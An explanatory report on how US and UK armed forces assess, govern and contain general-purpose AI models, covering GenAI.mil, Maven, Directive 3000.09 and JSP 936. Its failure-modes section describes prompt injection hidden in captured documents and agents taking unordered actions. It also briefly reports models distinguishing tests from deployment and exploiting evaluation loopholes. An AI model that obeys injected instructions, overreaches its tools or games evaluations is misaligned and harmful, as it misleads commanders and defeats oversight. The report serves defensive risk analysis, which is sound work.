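# Risk management and containment of general-purpose AI models in military systems

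## What general-purpose models are and how armed forces use them

A general-purpose model is an AI model that can do many tasks because its developer trained it on broad data rather than for one job. Large language models, which produce text, are the best-known kind, and a frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Armed forces buy these models from commercial suppliers. Their staff use them to draft memoranda, search files and summarise intelligence, and software companies build them into programs for planning and targeting. The suppliers did not design the models specifically for these jobs, so someone in the armed forces has to do risk management and containment, which means judging whether a model suits a given use, what harm it could cause there and how to limit that harm.

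### The model and the system around it

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "general-purpose AI" for both models and whole systems, but an approving official has to keep the two apart. A language model is a large file of numbers that does nothing on its own. A program uses the file to compute a likely continuation of the text it receives, one fragment at a time. A deployed system consists of the model, the hosting infrastructure (the servers and network on which it runs), the data that reaches it, the tools it can operate and the people who use it.

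A military headquarters might use a model to summarise intelligence reports for its planners. Search software selects the reports relevant to the next operation and copies their text into the model's input with an instruction to summarise them, an arrangement engineers call retrieval-augmented generation. The planners then work from the model's one-page summary. Moving the model to a server with an internet connection, or giving it access to a second collection of reports, would change the risks even if the model itself stayed the same.

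During the 2026 war with Iran, specialists at US Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo, built an AI tool that summarised incoming State Department cables and another that gave the commander an account of the previous 24 hours. The second did in about 15 seconds what had taken four to five people hours, according to The Vanguard USA's *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says*. The figures come from one official's interview with the outlet, and nobody has independently confirmed them.

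An agent is a model connected to tools so that it can take actions as well as produce text. The summariser, which only returns a page, would become an agent if an engineer gave it an email account and let it send the page to subordinate units. An integrator is a company that builds another company's model into its own product. The main American example is Palantir. *Cameron Stanley*, an ExecutiveGov report on remarks by the Pentagon's AI chief, describes it as the "prime software integrator" of the Maven Smart System. The planner may therefore use Palantir's software without ever dealing with the company that trained the model.

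### How a purpose-built model differs

Maven's image classifiers differ from general-purpose models. Maven began in April 2017 as a project to apply machine learning to drone footage. According to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*, its classifiers learned from millions of labelled pictures to detect and classify objects on a battlefield. Such a classifier takes a picture and returns a label from a fixed list. Suppose an evaluator shows it 1,000 new pictures of trucks and it recognizes 940. Its miss rate for similar pictures is 6 percent, with a margin of error of about 1.5 percentage points. That estimate may not hold for trucks in snow or camouflage, but the evaluator can collect pictures of trucks in those conditions and test the classifier on them.

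The summariser accepts any text, so nobody can list its inputs in advance. A test therefore covers only a sample of possible uses, and the evaluator has to argue that the sample resembles the real work. Good results on other tasks help less than one would expect, because the performance of leading systems is what Bengio and colleagues call "jagged". In early 2026 such systems answered expert-level science questions yet struggled to count objects in an image or to recover from basic errors in longer tasks. A high score on a law examination is thus weak evidence that a model will write good intelligence summaries. The evaluator has to name the task first and then test the model on it.

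A general-purpose model also has no fixed specification. The classifier should label a picture of a truck "truck", but two competent analysts will write different summaries of the same ten reports, and both may be good. Before anyone can compute the summariser's error rate, someone has to decide whether to count omissions, for example, or a "probably" that the summary turned into a plain statement. For the classifier, people did much of this work when they labelled the pictures. The buyer of a general-purpose model has to do it, and two offices that define errors differently will report different error rates for the same model.

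An armed force that commissions an image classifier can inspect the training pictures and notice, for example, that none shows a desert. It usually cannot see the training data of a commercial language model, so it cannot rule out that its test questions were in the data, which would inflate the score, or that a hostile party planted misleading text there. The assessor must rely on the supplier's account and on tests of the model's behaviour, which have become harder to trust. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real deployment and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed before release.

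Finally, suppliers often replace their models. Bengio and colleagues found that gains increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after the initial training, so a supplier can change a model's behaviour without building a new one. Test results apply only to the version tested. When the supplier replaces that version, the official who approved it has to decide which tests to repeat. If an assessment took longer than the interval between versions, it would always describe a model no longer in use.

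The flexibility that makes general-purpose models attractive also brings these drawbacks. A classifier needs a new set of labelled pictures for each new job, whereas a general-purpose model needs only an instruction in ordinary language. Transportation Command's chief data and AI officer told DefenseScoop, The Vanguard USA's source, that the specialists built about 33 applications in the first two weeks of the war, aiming to have a first working version of each within 24 hours. That is too little time for the kind of assessment a classifier receives. About half of the applications remain in use.

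### Where the US armed forces use them

The present arrangements began with four contracts to develop work processes that AI agents carry out. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced the awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI on 14 July 2025. Each contract had a ceiling of $200 million, the most the department may pay, so spending may be less than the $800 million total. OpenAI's contract came first. DefenseScoop reported that it covered prototypes in both "warfighting and enterprise domains" and was expected to be completed in July 2026. The CDAO also named routes by which models were already reaching users, including an Army workspace for the combatant commands and the Joint Staff, and models embedded in data platforms such as Maven.

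The office became the Super Intelligence Office on 13 November 2026, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office*, after an executive order directed federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Under Marine Corps guidance on the order, both terms cover the same technologies, and the rules on security, acquisition and responsible use are unchanged.

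Unclassified office work has the most users. On 9 December 2025, the Department of Defense, which the administration also calls the War Department, launched GenAI.mil, a website that gives its staff access to commercial models. The department presented Google's Gemini for Government as the first of several models and promised access to all civilians, contractors and military personnel (War Department, 2025). Google Cloud (2025) put the civilian and military workforce at 3 million. The platform is certified at Impact Level 5, a Pentagon security grade for cloud services, and may process controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret. According to *Hegseth Memo Instructs Defense Dept. to Use Military AI Platform* (Arroyo, 2025), Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth suggested in a memorandum that staff use it to write documents and conduct research.

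Google had the platform largely to itself for almost nine months. The Pentagon announced a partnership with OpenAI in February 2026, but ChatGPT arrived only on 31 August, together with xAI's Grok (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reports that ChatGPT first went through months of security testing. The military version is for document-heavy work in planning, policy, logistics and administration, according to *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* (Lopez).

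The number of GenAI.mil users has grown quickly, though the published figures count different things. *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (Constantin, 2026) gives the first number for the launch and the second for June 2026, and describes the second as daily users, which other reports do not. MeriTalk's *DOD Adds ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* reports the Pentagon's claim of one million "unique users" in the first two months, which is a running total. *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026) gives the July figure, and *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) gives the September one. None of these figures measures how much people rely on the answers. Users quoted in BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot* praised the platform for memoranda, slides and award packages, though some doubted that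 it could do much more. The number of custom agents matters more for risk. By July the platform supported more than 100,000 of them, according to *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026), so any account of what models do on GenAI.mil has to cover these agents as well as the three suppliers.

Less is publicly known about the use of these models on classified networks. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) reports that in May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to deploy their models on such networks. Anthropic, which was in dispute with the Pentagon over limits on military use, was not among them. Officials have also wanted to take GenAI.mil to higher classification levels since the day it opened. Edwards quotes the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, as still "looking at" that step in the summer of 2026, which is hard to reconcile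 with a statement in the same article that models from seven suppliers already run on the platform at Impact Levels 6 and 7, above the unclassified levels. Computing power is one practical obstacle, because the department cannot use commercial data centres to train a model on classified data, according to James Mazol, a deputy under secretary of defense, quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026).

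Errors can do the most direct harm in mission software. The Maven Smart System, a government-owned platform developed by Palantir, combines intelligence reports, drone video, satellite imagery and maps for commanders and analysts. Officials say the military uses it to process about 6 million pages of text a day (Terrill 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). Mazol put its users at about 50,000 in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September. Tom's Hardware gave "more than 20,000 active users" in March, perhaps because it counted only active ones. Stanley credits Maven with helping the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of the Iran war. That figure covers the whole platform, which includes image classifiers and ordinary database software as well as language models, and officials have not published how much of the targeting work each did. Court filings from June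 2026 disclosed that a government version of Grok ran inside Maven during the war.

The settings are becoming less separate. Until October 2026, the Marine Corps could use Maven only on the secret-level network and only in certain commands; a new licence lets every command use it on any network a Marine may use. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes Stanley as saying that Maven replaced "six, eight, ten" older data systems. Its uses now extend to logistics and budgeting. An official who approves a model for one part of such a platform should expect requests to use it in others.

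### What can go wrong, and what managing it means

The intelligence summariser can fail in at least five ways, and they call for different remedies.

- It can produce a false statement. A report says that a bridge is down, the summary says that it stands, and a convoy takes that road. The sentence reads as smoothly as a true one because the same computation produced both. Checking every line against the reports would catch the error and would also use up much of the time that the summary saved.
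- It can leak. The plain case is a summary that reaches someone without clearance for the reports behind it. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* relays a subtler one from Garrett Lee of Broadcom, which sells security software. A model with permitted access to maintenance, supply, readiness and deployment data could work out which units will be weakest in the next 60 days, an assessment that no single document contains. Lee's case is hypothetical, but access rules that work document by document would not prevent it.
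- An adversary can manipulate it. Someone who expects a document to be captured, or a web page to be collected, can hide in it an instruction to leave a certain brigade out of any summary. The model receives reports and commands as one stream of text and may follow the instruction. This is prompt injection.
- It can take an unauthorised action, if it is an agent. A summariser with an email account might send a draft to the wrong headquarters, and one with access to a tasking system might request a drone flight that no officer ordered.
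- People can put it to a use nobody approved. Planners who like the summaries may start asking the model to rank the targets in them. The model need not malfunction at all for this to happen; the tests covered summaries, and nobody knows how good the rankings are.

Risk management is the process of identifying such failures, measuring how likely and how harmful they are, reducing them, accepting what remains and monitoring the system in use. For the summariser, the staff would write down the five failures and who would suffer from each. They might then run the model on several hundred old reports and have analysts count the errors. To reduce the risk, they might require a link from each sentence of a summary to its source and withhold the email account. A named official has to accept the remaining risk, called residual risk, or refuse the system. After approval, someone has to keep sampling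 the summaries and watch for a change of model version, since either can show that the earlier measurements no longer hold.

Containment means the measures that limit what a deployed model can reach, do or be used for, and that let people stop or remove it. For the summariser, these could be read-only access to one collection of reports, a server with no outside connection, a contract term that confines the model to summaries, and a switch that returns the work to human analysts. Unlike training a model to behave well, technical limits hold even when the model behaves badly. A model without an email account cannot send email, even if it tries to follow a hidden instruction to do so. These limits do not protect against the sentence about the bridge, because it reaches the planners in the summaries that the system is meant to provide.

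## Finding the American rules that apply before use

The rules for using general-purpose models in the US armed forces are spread across acts of Congress, presidential memoranda, Pentagon directives and voluntary guides, some of which predate the wide use of language models. Which of them apply depends mainly on how the model will be used. An official might receive three requests for the same commercial model. A headquarters wants it to draft memoranda. A targeting staff wants it to read intelligence reports and rank possible targets for an officer to choose from. A drone programme wants it to decide what the aircraft attacks.

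### How far each kind of document binds

An act of Congress binds the Pentagon until Congress changes it, and a presidential memorandum binds the departments it addresses until a president withdraws it. Pentagon directives and instructions are standing orders to the military services and defence agencies, though the department can revise them or grant exceptions. A memorandum from the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Defense also carries authority but often sets goals without a procedure for checking whether they are met. Voluntary guides are binding only if an order or contract makes them so.

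These differences have mattered more since 9 January 2026, when Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth issued his AI strategy memorandum. It provides for a board that can waive non-statutory requirements, and it lists testing and authorities to operate as possible obstacles to speed. An official who relies on a requirement should therefore know whether Congress or the department imposed it.

### Security rules for every system

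All three requests fall under DoD Instruction 8510.01, which the Pentagon's chief information officer issues for every part of the department to follow. *Pathway to AI Readiness*, a web page of staff resources from the Chief Digital & Artificial Intelligence Office, describes it as the source of the department's cybersecurity Risk Management Framework. The instruction requires an authorising official to accept the security risk before a system runs, whether the system is an office server or the computer in a drone. It covers only security, so a drafting assistant can satisfy it and still write false sentences.

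A newer instruction matters if staff will use the drafting assistant to write code. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that it took effect on 8 September 2026. Developers may not put non-public information into a generative AI service unless the service runs on the department's own information systems and is approved for staff use. They must treat AI-generated code as unverified, review it as they would code written by a person, and record the models and versions they used. A person must approve any AI-generated change to a security-critical or safety-critical function. A clerk who asks the assistant for a spreadsheet script may not consider this software development, so the official should decide in advance whether the approval covers it.

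### What Congress requires

The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, mostly orders the Pentagon to write rules. Section 1512 gave the department 180 days, until mid-June 2026, to adopt a policy on the cybersecurity and governance of AI systems. Section 1513 orders a security framework for AI technologies that the department will then write into its contract rules. Section 1533 creates a team to oversee AI model assessment and requires a common assessment framework by 1 June 2027. These sections could eventually give the official a shared standard, but they do not yet set a test that the drafting assistant or the ranking model has to pass.

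Section 1532 has a more immediate effect. It directs the department to exclude AI from the Chinese company DeepSeek and its parent, High-Flyer, with limited exceptions. An integrator can build a product on another company's model without saying so, so the official has to ask which model the product uses.

Congress has so far preferred to require information about autonomous weapons, and none of the provisions described here prohibits them. The fiscal 2024 act requires the Secretary of Defense to notify the defence committees of any change to the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons within 30 days. The 2025 act requires regular reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, and the 2026 act also requires notice of waivers.

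Congress usually completes the annual act in December. Until the fiscal 2027 act becomes law, the AI sections of the House and Senate bills are proposals. The bipartisan Senate bill to expand oversight of the Pentagon's AI, which Vincent reported in 2026, is also a proposal. Congress often amends one year's deadlines in the next year's act, so the official should check whether the fiscal 2027 act has become law before relying on the dates above.

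### The national security framework of October 2024

The Biden administration issued the most specific American rules on risky national security uses of AI. In October 2024 it released National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25) together with a *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security*. *National Security Memorandum on AI*, an entry in the AGORA catalogue of AI policies, classes the memorandum as applying primarily to government rather than companies.

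The framework prohibited agencies from using AI to track people solely because they exercised constitutional rights, or to remove human control from actions critical to a president's decision on nuclear weapons. Agencies could not use AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike unless the system had undergone rigorous testing and trained, responsible staff oversaw the estimates. They could not circulate an intelligence report based solely on AI output without warning readers.

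A second group of uses, called high-impact, was allowed under extra conditions. A use was high-impact if an AI output served as a principal basis for a decision that could create significant risks, such as risks to safety or human rights. Before such a use, the agency had to complete a risk assessment that compared the expected benefit with the possible harm and examined the quality of the data. It also had to test the system in realistic conditions, obtain an evaluation from people outside the development team, train the operators and monitor the results. An agency's chief AI officer could waive a requirement by finding in writing that meeting it would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations.

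The ranking model would probably have qualified as high-impact, since an officer might strike a target largely because the model ranked it first. If its ranking took expected civilian casualties into account, the rule on casualty estimates would also have applied. Neither the high-impact category nor the casualty rule would normally have covered the drafting assistant, at least until someone used it for a finished intelligence report.

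The framework has almost certainly lost its legal force. On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), which is addressed to the Secretary of Defense among others. Edwards's *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (2026) reports that it rescinds and replaces NSM-25 "and associated guidance". The framework was the main such guidance and drew its authority from NSM-25. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* says more cautiously that the memorandum revokes "certain restrictions" from the Biden years.

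The Pentagon's readiness page still listed the framework in late August 2026, after a president had withdrawn it, and described it as guidance to agencies that use AI in defence. The listing does not put the framework back into force, and probably nobody had updated the page. An official should not cite the framework as a current obligation, or assume that a supplier's reference to it proves compliance with anything. If an approval depends on whether the framework still applies, the department's lawyers should confirm its status in writing. A service that copied the framework's practices into its own regulations still has to follow them until it changes those regulations.

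NSPM-11 replaces the framework with broader aims. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), agencies are to speed up adoption and ensure that the systems they field are "robust, steerable, controllable". Edwards adds that the policy prohibits the use of AI for censorship, ideological bias or unlawful surveillance. EPIC, an American privacy organisation, argues in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum "pays lip service" to constitutional rights and civil liberties. The memorandum gives the official less detail than the framework, which specified an independent evaluation and realistic testing. "Controllable" could justify either a demanding test of the ranking model or a light one.

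### The tenets and the voluntary guides

The Pentagon's own principles survive from earlier administrations. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, traces their history in GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*. The Secretary of Defense adopted five ethical principles in February 2020: military AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The last of these includes the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. In May 2021 the Deputy Secretary added the six Responsible AI tenets, which concern how the department should put the principles into practice:

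- governance, meaning oversight structures and clear responsibility
- warfighter trust, which depends on training, testing and monitoring
- attention to risk throughout a product's development, purchase and use
- validation of requirements, so that the specification for a system reflects the principles
- a wider ecosystem of cooperation with industry, universities and allies
- a workforce that understands AI

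In 2022 the department's Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway turned the tenets into 64 lines of effort. The Pentagon's AI office supplies the guidance and the services and agencies carry it out, so the official's first contact should be the Responsible AI lead in the organisation that wants the model. The tenets have less force than an instruction. In KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, Alissa Czyz, who directed GAO's review, calls the document containing them "a memo" and says it signals what the department wants people to implement. An official can ask the sponsor of the ranking model how its requirements reflect the tenets, but would need a firmer basis to refuse authorisation over a poor answer.

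Two voluntary documents help with the analysis itself. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian agency, published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 for any organisation that wants it. Despite the similar name, it is separate from the cybersecurity framework in Instruction 8510.01. It divides the work into four functions, which for the drafting assistant might look like this:

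- Govern. The headquarters decides who is responsible for the assistant, who may change it and who can switch it off.
- Map. Staff describe the memoranda it will draft, the information they will enter and the people whom an error could harm.
- Measure. They run a sample of old tasks through the assistant and count the false statements and omissions.
- Manage. They correct the most serious problems, decide whether to accept the residual risk and plan what to do if the assistant fails later.

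In July 2024 NIST added a profile for generative AI, which lists 12 risks that such systems create or worsen. They include "confabulation" (NIST's word for confident false statements), excessive reliance by users, and weaknesses in components from other companies. Neither NIST document sets an acceptable error rate. NIST wrote both for organisations of every kind, so the targeting staff would itself have to add the military consequences of a mistake.

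The Pentagon's AI office tried to fill that gap with the Defense AI Guide on Risk, part of a toolkit it released in 2023. The guide, which is also voluntary, adapts NIST's approach to defence and lists social, technological, operational, political, economic and sustainability factors for staff to consider. For the ranking model, an operational factor might be the loss of a data feed during a battle, and a political factor might be the reaction of an ally whose territory appears on the list.

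### The January 2026 memorandum and its deadlines

Hegseth's memorandum binds the department and instead pushes it to adopt AI faster. GAO summarises it as a call for an "AI first" force on a wartime footing, with new timelines and metrics for the effect of AI on missions. The department aims to deploy new models within 30 days of their public release, which is the deadline that most affects an approving official. It is to treat a supplier's ability to meet that schedule as a main criterion when it buys models. The memorandum also gave officials 180 days to write "any lawful use" terms into AI contracts.

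Thirty days leaves little time for the mission testing that the ranking model needs. The department has not always kept to that pace even for office work. ChatGPT reached GenAI.mil more than six months after the partnership with OpenAI became public. Approving a new supplier takes longer than approving a new version from an existing one, so later updates may come closer to the target.

The memorandum also changed the Pentagon's meaning of "Responsible AI". According to GAO, it "clarified" that Responsible AI must use models free from suppliers' usage policies that may limit lawful military applications, and it made model objectivity a primary procurement criterion. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that Hegseth also told the AI office to align existing AI policy with his directives. An official who reads "Responsible AI" in a 2026 document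 should therefore check whether it refers to the 2021 tenets, the new procurement conditions or both.

Hegseth's reason, given in a speech at SpaceX the same month and quoted by KJZZ, was that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". His argument covers the whole force. It may be right for drafting memoranda, where a person can correct a bad sentence before it goes out, but it is much weaker for a model that directs a weapon, because nobody can undo a strike. The department's rules on security and weapons still apply despite the deadlines. A sponsor who wants to skip one to meet a deadline needs a waiver from someone with the power to grant it, and the authorising official should ask to see that waiver.

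### Directive 3000.09 and the weapon

DoD Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems, is the main rule for the drone and binds the whole department. The Deputy Secretary of Defense issued the current version in January 2023, replacing one from 2012. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

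Both kinds of weapon must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, which does not mean that a person must approve every shot. To meet this standard, developers must show through realistic testing that the weapon works as expected against an adapting enemy and stays within the time and area the commander intended or, if it cannot, breaks off or asks for instructions. The directive also requires AI in these weapons to conform to the ethical principles and the 2022 plan, so those documents have more force for weapons than for office software.

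Under Defense Department Directive 3000.09, a drone that uses a language model to choose its targets would need senior approval twice. The Under Secretary for Policy, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff review such a weapon before formal development. A second review takes place before fielding, with the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment replacing the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. The directive exempts some supervised defensive systems, such as those that protect a ship or base against a sudden salvo of missiles, and the Deputy Secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

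These demands are hard to meet with a general-purpose model because its inputs are open-ended and it is updated frequently. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology says in Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) that people can exercise judgment over a military AI system only if they understand its operating boundaries. He says they learn those boundaries through development, rigorous testing and training. A sponsor who cannot state the boundaries of the drone's model is not ready for a senior review.

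The 2023 text of Directive 3000.09 may not last. NSPM-11 directs the Pentagon to update it, according to Rocco's *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*, written for an advocacy group. The law firm Crowell & Moring expects a revision soon and writes in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) that it could "potentially radically" change the American approach. Before applying the 2023 text, the official should check the issue date on the department's list of directives. The official can also look for the notice that the Secretary must send to Congress after any change.

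### Whether target ranking falls outside the directive

Read literally, the 2023 text of the directive does not cover the ranking model. The directive governs weapon systems, and the model only displays a list on an officer's screen and cannot fire anything. The officer may order a strike, ask for more reconnaissance or do nothing. If a strike follows, a crew carries it out with a weapon that went through its own approval.

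The contrary reading rests on the directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon. That definition covers weapons that use autonomy to cue potential targets to an operator or to prioritise selected targets, provided that the operator decides which to engage. Ranking targets is close to both functions. If engineers connect the list to a launcher, so that one click sends the chosen target's coordinates to the missile, the model performs a function listed in the definition as part of a system that can fire. An official should treat that combination as a semi-autonomous weapon and apply the directive's requirements for design and testing.

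Even then, the senior reviewers would not examine it, because the directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons from their review. Under either reading, the ranking model can therefore reach use without senior review as long as an officer formally selects the target. If the software starts sending coordinates automatically unless the officer objects, the officer no longer selects the target. The system would then meet the definition of an autonomous weapon, and the full process would apply unless an exemption covered it.

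The difficult case is an officer who does click but has no time to think. If the model nominates 80 targets in an hour, one officer has 45 seconds for each. The directive doesn't specify a minimum time or what evidence the officer must see. Daniels warns of service members who default to a machine's judgment, and a ranked list encourages this because the model has already done the comparison that the officer would otherwise make. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) favours updating the definitions and calls the lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means a critical gap. A better definition of the weapon would help with ranking models only if it also covered software that shapes the choice of targets.

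The loss of the 2024 framework therefore matters most for this request. Its rules on casualty estimates and high-impact uses applied to advice given before a strike, whether or not the software was part of a weapon. The law of war still requires the officer to distinguish fighters from civilians and take feasible precautions, but it does not prescribe how to test a language model. An official can fill part of this gap by requiring, as conditions of approval, a diagram of where the list goes after the officer sees it, a limit on nominations per officer, and a new decision on Directive 3000.09 before anyone connects the software to a weapon.

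The table sets out the position for the three requests under the 2023 text of the directive.

| Rule | Issuer and force | Drafting assistant | Target-ranking model | Model that directs a weapon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2026 act | Congress; binding | Exclusion of DeepSeek models; common assessment framework due in 2027 | Same | Same, plus notice to Congress of waivers |
| NSPM-11 | President; binding, in general terms | Applies | Applies | Applies, and orders an update of Directive 3000.09 |
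| October 2024 framework | Biden administration; almost certainly rescinded | Useful as a checklist | Useful as a checklist, especially for casualty estimates | Useful as a checklist |
| Instruction 8510.01 | Pentagon chief information officer; binding | Applies | Applies | Applies |
| Directive 3000.09 | Deputy Secretary of Defense; binding | Does not apply | Applies only if the model forms part of a weapon system; no senior review while an operator selects | Applies, with two senior reviews unless exempt or waived |
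| January 2026 memorandum | Secretary of Defense; binding | 30-day deployment target | Same | Same target, with no repeal of the weapons rules |
| Responsible AI tenets | Deputy Secretary of Defense; policy without an instruction's force | Apply | Apply | Apply, with added force through Directive 3000.09 |
| NIST framework and Defense AI Guide on Risk | NIST and the Pentagon's AI office; voluntary | Helpful | Helpful, with military harms added | Helpful, but no substitute for weapons testing |

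### What GAO found when it asked about the tenets

GAO's review of 14 October 2026 gives some evidence of how closely projects follow the tenets. It covers military AI in general, including automatic target recognition and AI agents, so its results do not measure general-purpose models specifically. GAO questioned 10 parts of the department, including the Army, the Navy, Cyber Command and the Defense Intelligence Agency, and one official from each answered for one project.

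Six of the 10 officials said their teams had identified risks in using the system in an operational environment, according to an NPR report carried by KJZZ. Every useful military system carries some operational risk, and a team that has found risks has at least looked for them, so the number is less alarming than it sounds. The four teams that had identified none may have had simpler projects or looked less hard.

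More worryingly, four officials said their projects' requirements were not aligned with the tenets. EconoTimes puts it more strongly, reporting that no requirement in those four cases matched them. Testers usually check a system against its requirements, so a safeguard missing from the requirements may never be tested. Seven officials said someone would continuously monitor their system's outputs after deployment, but three did not know whether anyone would.

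Most of the projects had also taken at least initial steps towards the tenets, and Czyz pointed out that some were still at an early stage. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog summary of the review, reports that nine of the 10 organisations had set up, or begun to set up, oversight bodies in their guidance. It also reports two complaints directly relevant to commercial models. A Marine Corps respondent said the Responsible AI tools were unavailable in the classified environment, and an Air Force respondent said suppliers' proprietary models lacked transparency about data and algorithms.

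GAO's figures can show that the tenets failed to reach some projects, but not how many across the department. They cover ten projects in a department that had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026 and probably had more, and GAO cautions against generalising from them. Officials also reported on their own work. The survey ran from June to August 2025, before GenAI.mil opened and before Hegseth's memorandum, although GAO updated its summaries of the projects to March 2026.

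GAO's findings about the central office are better supported, because they come from the office's own officials and records. In February 2026, the Responsible AI Division, which guides the rest of the department, had filled three of its 10 authorised posts. Its officials thought they were unlikely to fill the others during a restructuring. In April, 29 of the 64 lines of effort in the 2022 plan were still incomplete.

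The Responsible AI Working Council, where the services share problems and methods, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials said other work, including guidance on generative AI, had taken priority. Four organisations told GAO that they had difficulties during that period that collaboration could have eased. The council still has no charter setting out its duties or how often it meets, although the Department of Defense instructed it in the 2022 plan to adopt one. An official with a hard case, such as the ranking model, may therefore find few people at the centre to ask.

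GAO recommended a charter for the council and action on the division's staffing. It also suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to carry out older recommendations. Executive Gov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* lists these as clarifying responsibilities for AI collaboration and setting an owner and timeline for identifying the AI workforce. Three Democratic senators had raised a similar concern on 21 September, writing that agencies were putting rapid adoption ahead of effective governance.

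In an email, the Pentagon agreed with both of GAO's recommendations. A GAO representative told NPR that the Pentagon had carried out neither by 22 October. The Pentagon did not respond when NPR asked when it would.

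## How the rules differ in other countries and alliances

Unlike the United States, Britain has put most of its requirements for military AI into one document. NATO relies on six principles, and the European Union exempts military uses from its main AI law. Officials can compare these arrangements by asking who approves a use, whether riskier uses need more senior approval, what testing the rules require, and whether they mention general-purpose models.

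### The United Kingdom

Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936) sets the British rules. Its first part, the UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), applies to all ministry staff at every stage of a system's life and separates what they "must" do from what they "should" do. The current public version, dated November 2024, provides for a review at least every two years. One is now due, but no amended version appears to be public. The second part, which contains guidance and a toolkit for assessing ethical risk, is not public.

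JSP 936 explicitly lists large language models among the software it covers, giving human resources applications as an example. It also covers AI that supports decisions, such as tools that develop courses of action or plan logistics. It excludes common office tools such as Microsoft Copilot when the material they produce carries little risk. Of the three requests the American official received, the ranking model and the drone would clearly be in scope. The drafting assistant would probably be in scope when used for a minister's briefing on a strike, but not for a notice about parking. An official could settle this in advance by listing the kinds of document staff may draft with it.

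In Britain, riskier military uses of AI need more senior approval. Project staff rate each use from minor to critical by how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. The organisation that runs the project, such as the Army, can approve minor and moderate uses or delegate the decision. Major uses go to a defence-wide body, such as the ministry's investment committee. Severe and critical uses go to the Second Permanent Under Secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants, and in exceptional cases to ministers. The American weapons directive instead reserves senior review for weapons that select their own targets. A British ranking model could therefore be referred to a minister even if an officer selects every target.

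The rating is based on residual risk, which assumes that every safeguard is in place and works as intended. If staff rate the ranking model "major" on its own but "moderate" once an officer checks the evidence for each target, the Army can approve it without asking anyone above. If officers later accept targets after a glance, the safeguard has failed and the decision should have been made at a higher level. War on the Rocks' *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (2026) cites reports that officers in Gaza spent only 20 seconds reviewing a target that an algorithm had identified. Before accepting the lower rating, the approving official should ask for a trial that measures how often officers catch errors planted in the target list.

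Each organisation in the UK Ministry of Defence also has a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who makes sure it has procedures for governing AI. The ministry's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) lists 17 organisations with such an officer, from the Army to the Hydrographic Office. The officers submit annual statements of assurance, which must be supported by auditable evidence. They do not develop, test or certify systems, so their statements do not prove that anyone has tested a particular model.

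For testing, the project team has to define the conditions in which the model will operate, demonstrate its performance across them, and show that it behaves safely when it receives inputs from outside them. A separate team has to verify the results with its own data. After an update, the project team has to test old behaviours as well as new ones. JSP 936 sets no pass mark, but the more people will rely on the system, the stronger the evidence has to be. Where AI replaces human work, the existing standard of that work can serve as a benchmark. For the intelligence summariser, analysts could summarise the same 200 sets of reports as the model, and the ministry could accept the model only if it made no more errors than they did. The Defence AI Centre has since published a handbook for practitioners, which the law firm Burges Salmon considers an important indication of how the ministry expects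 suppliers to design and document their systems.

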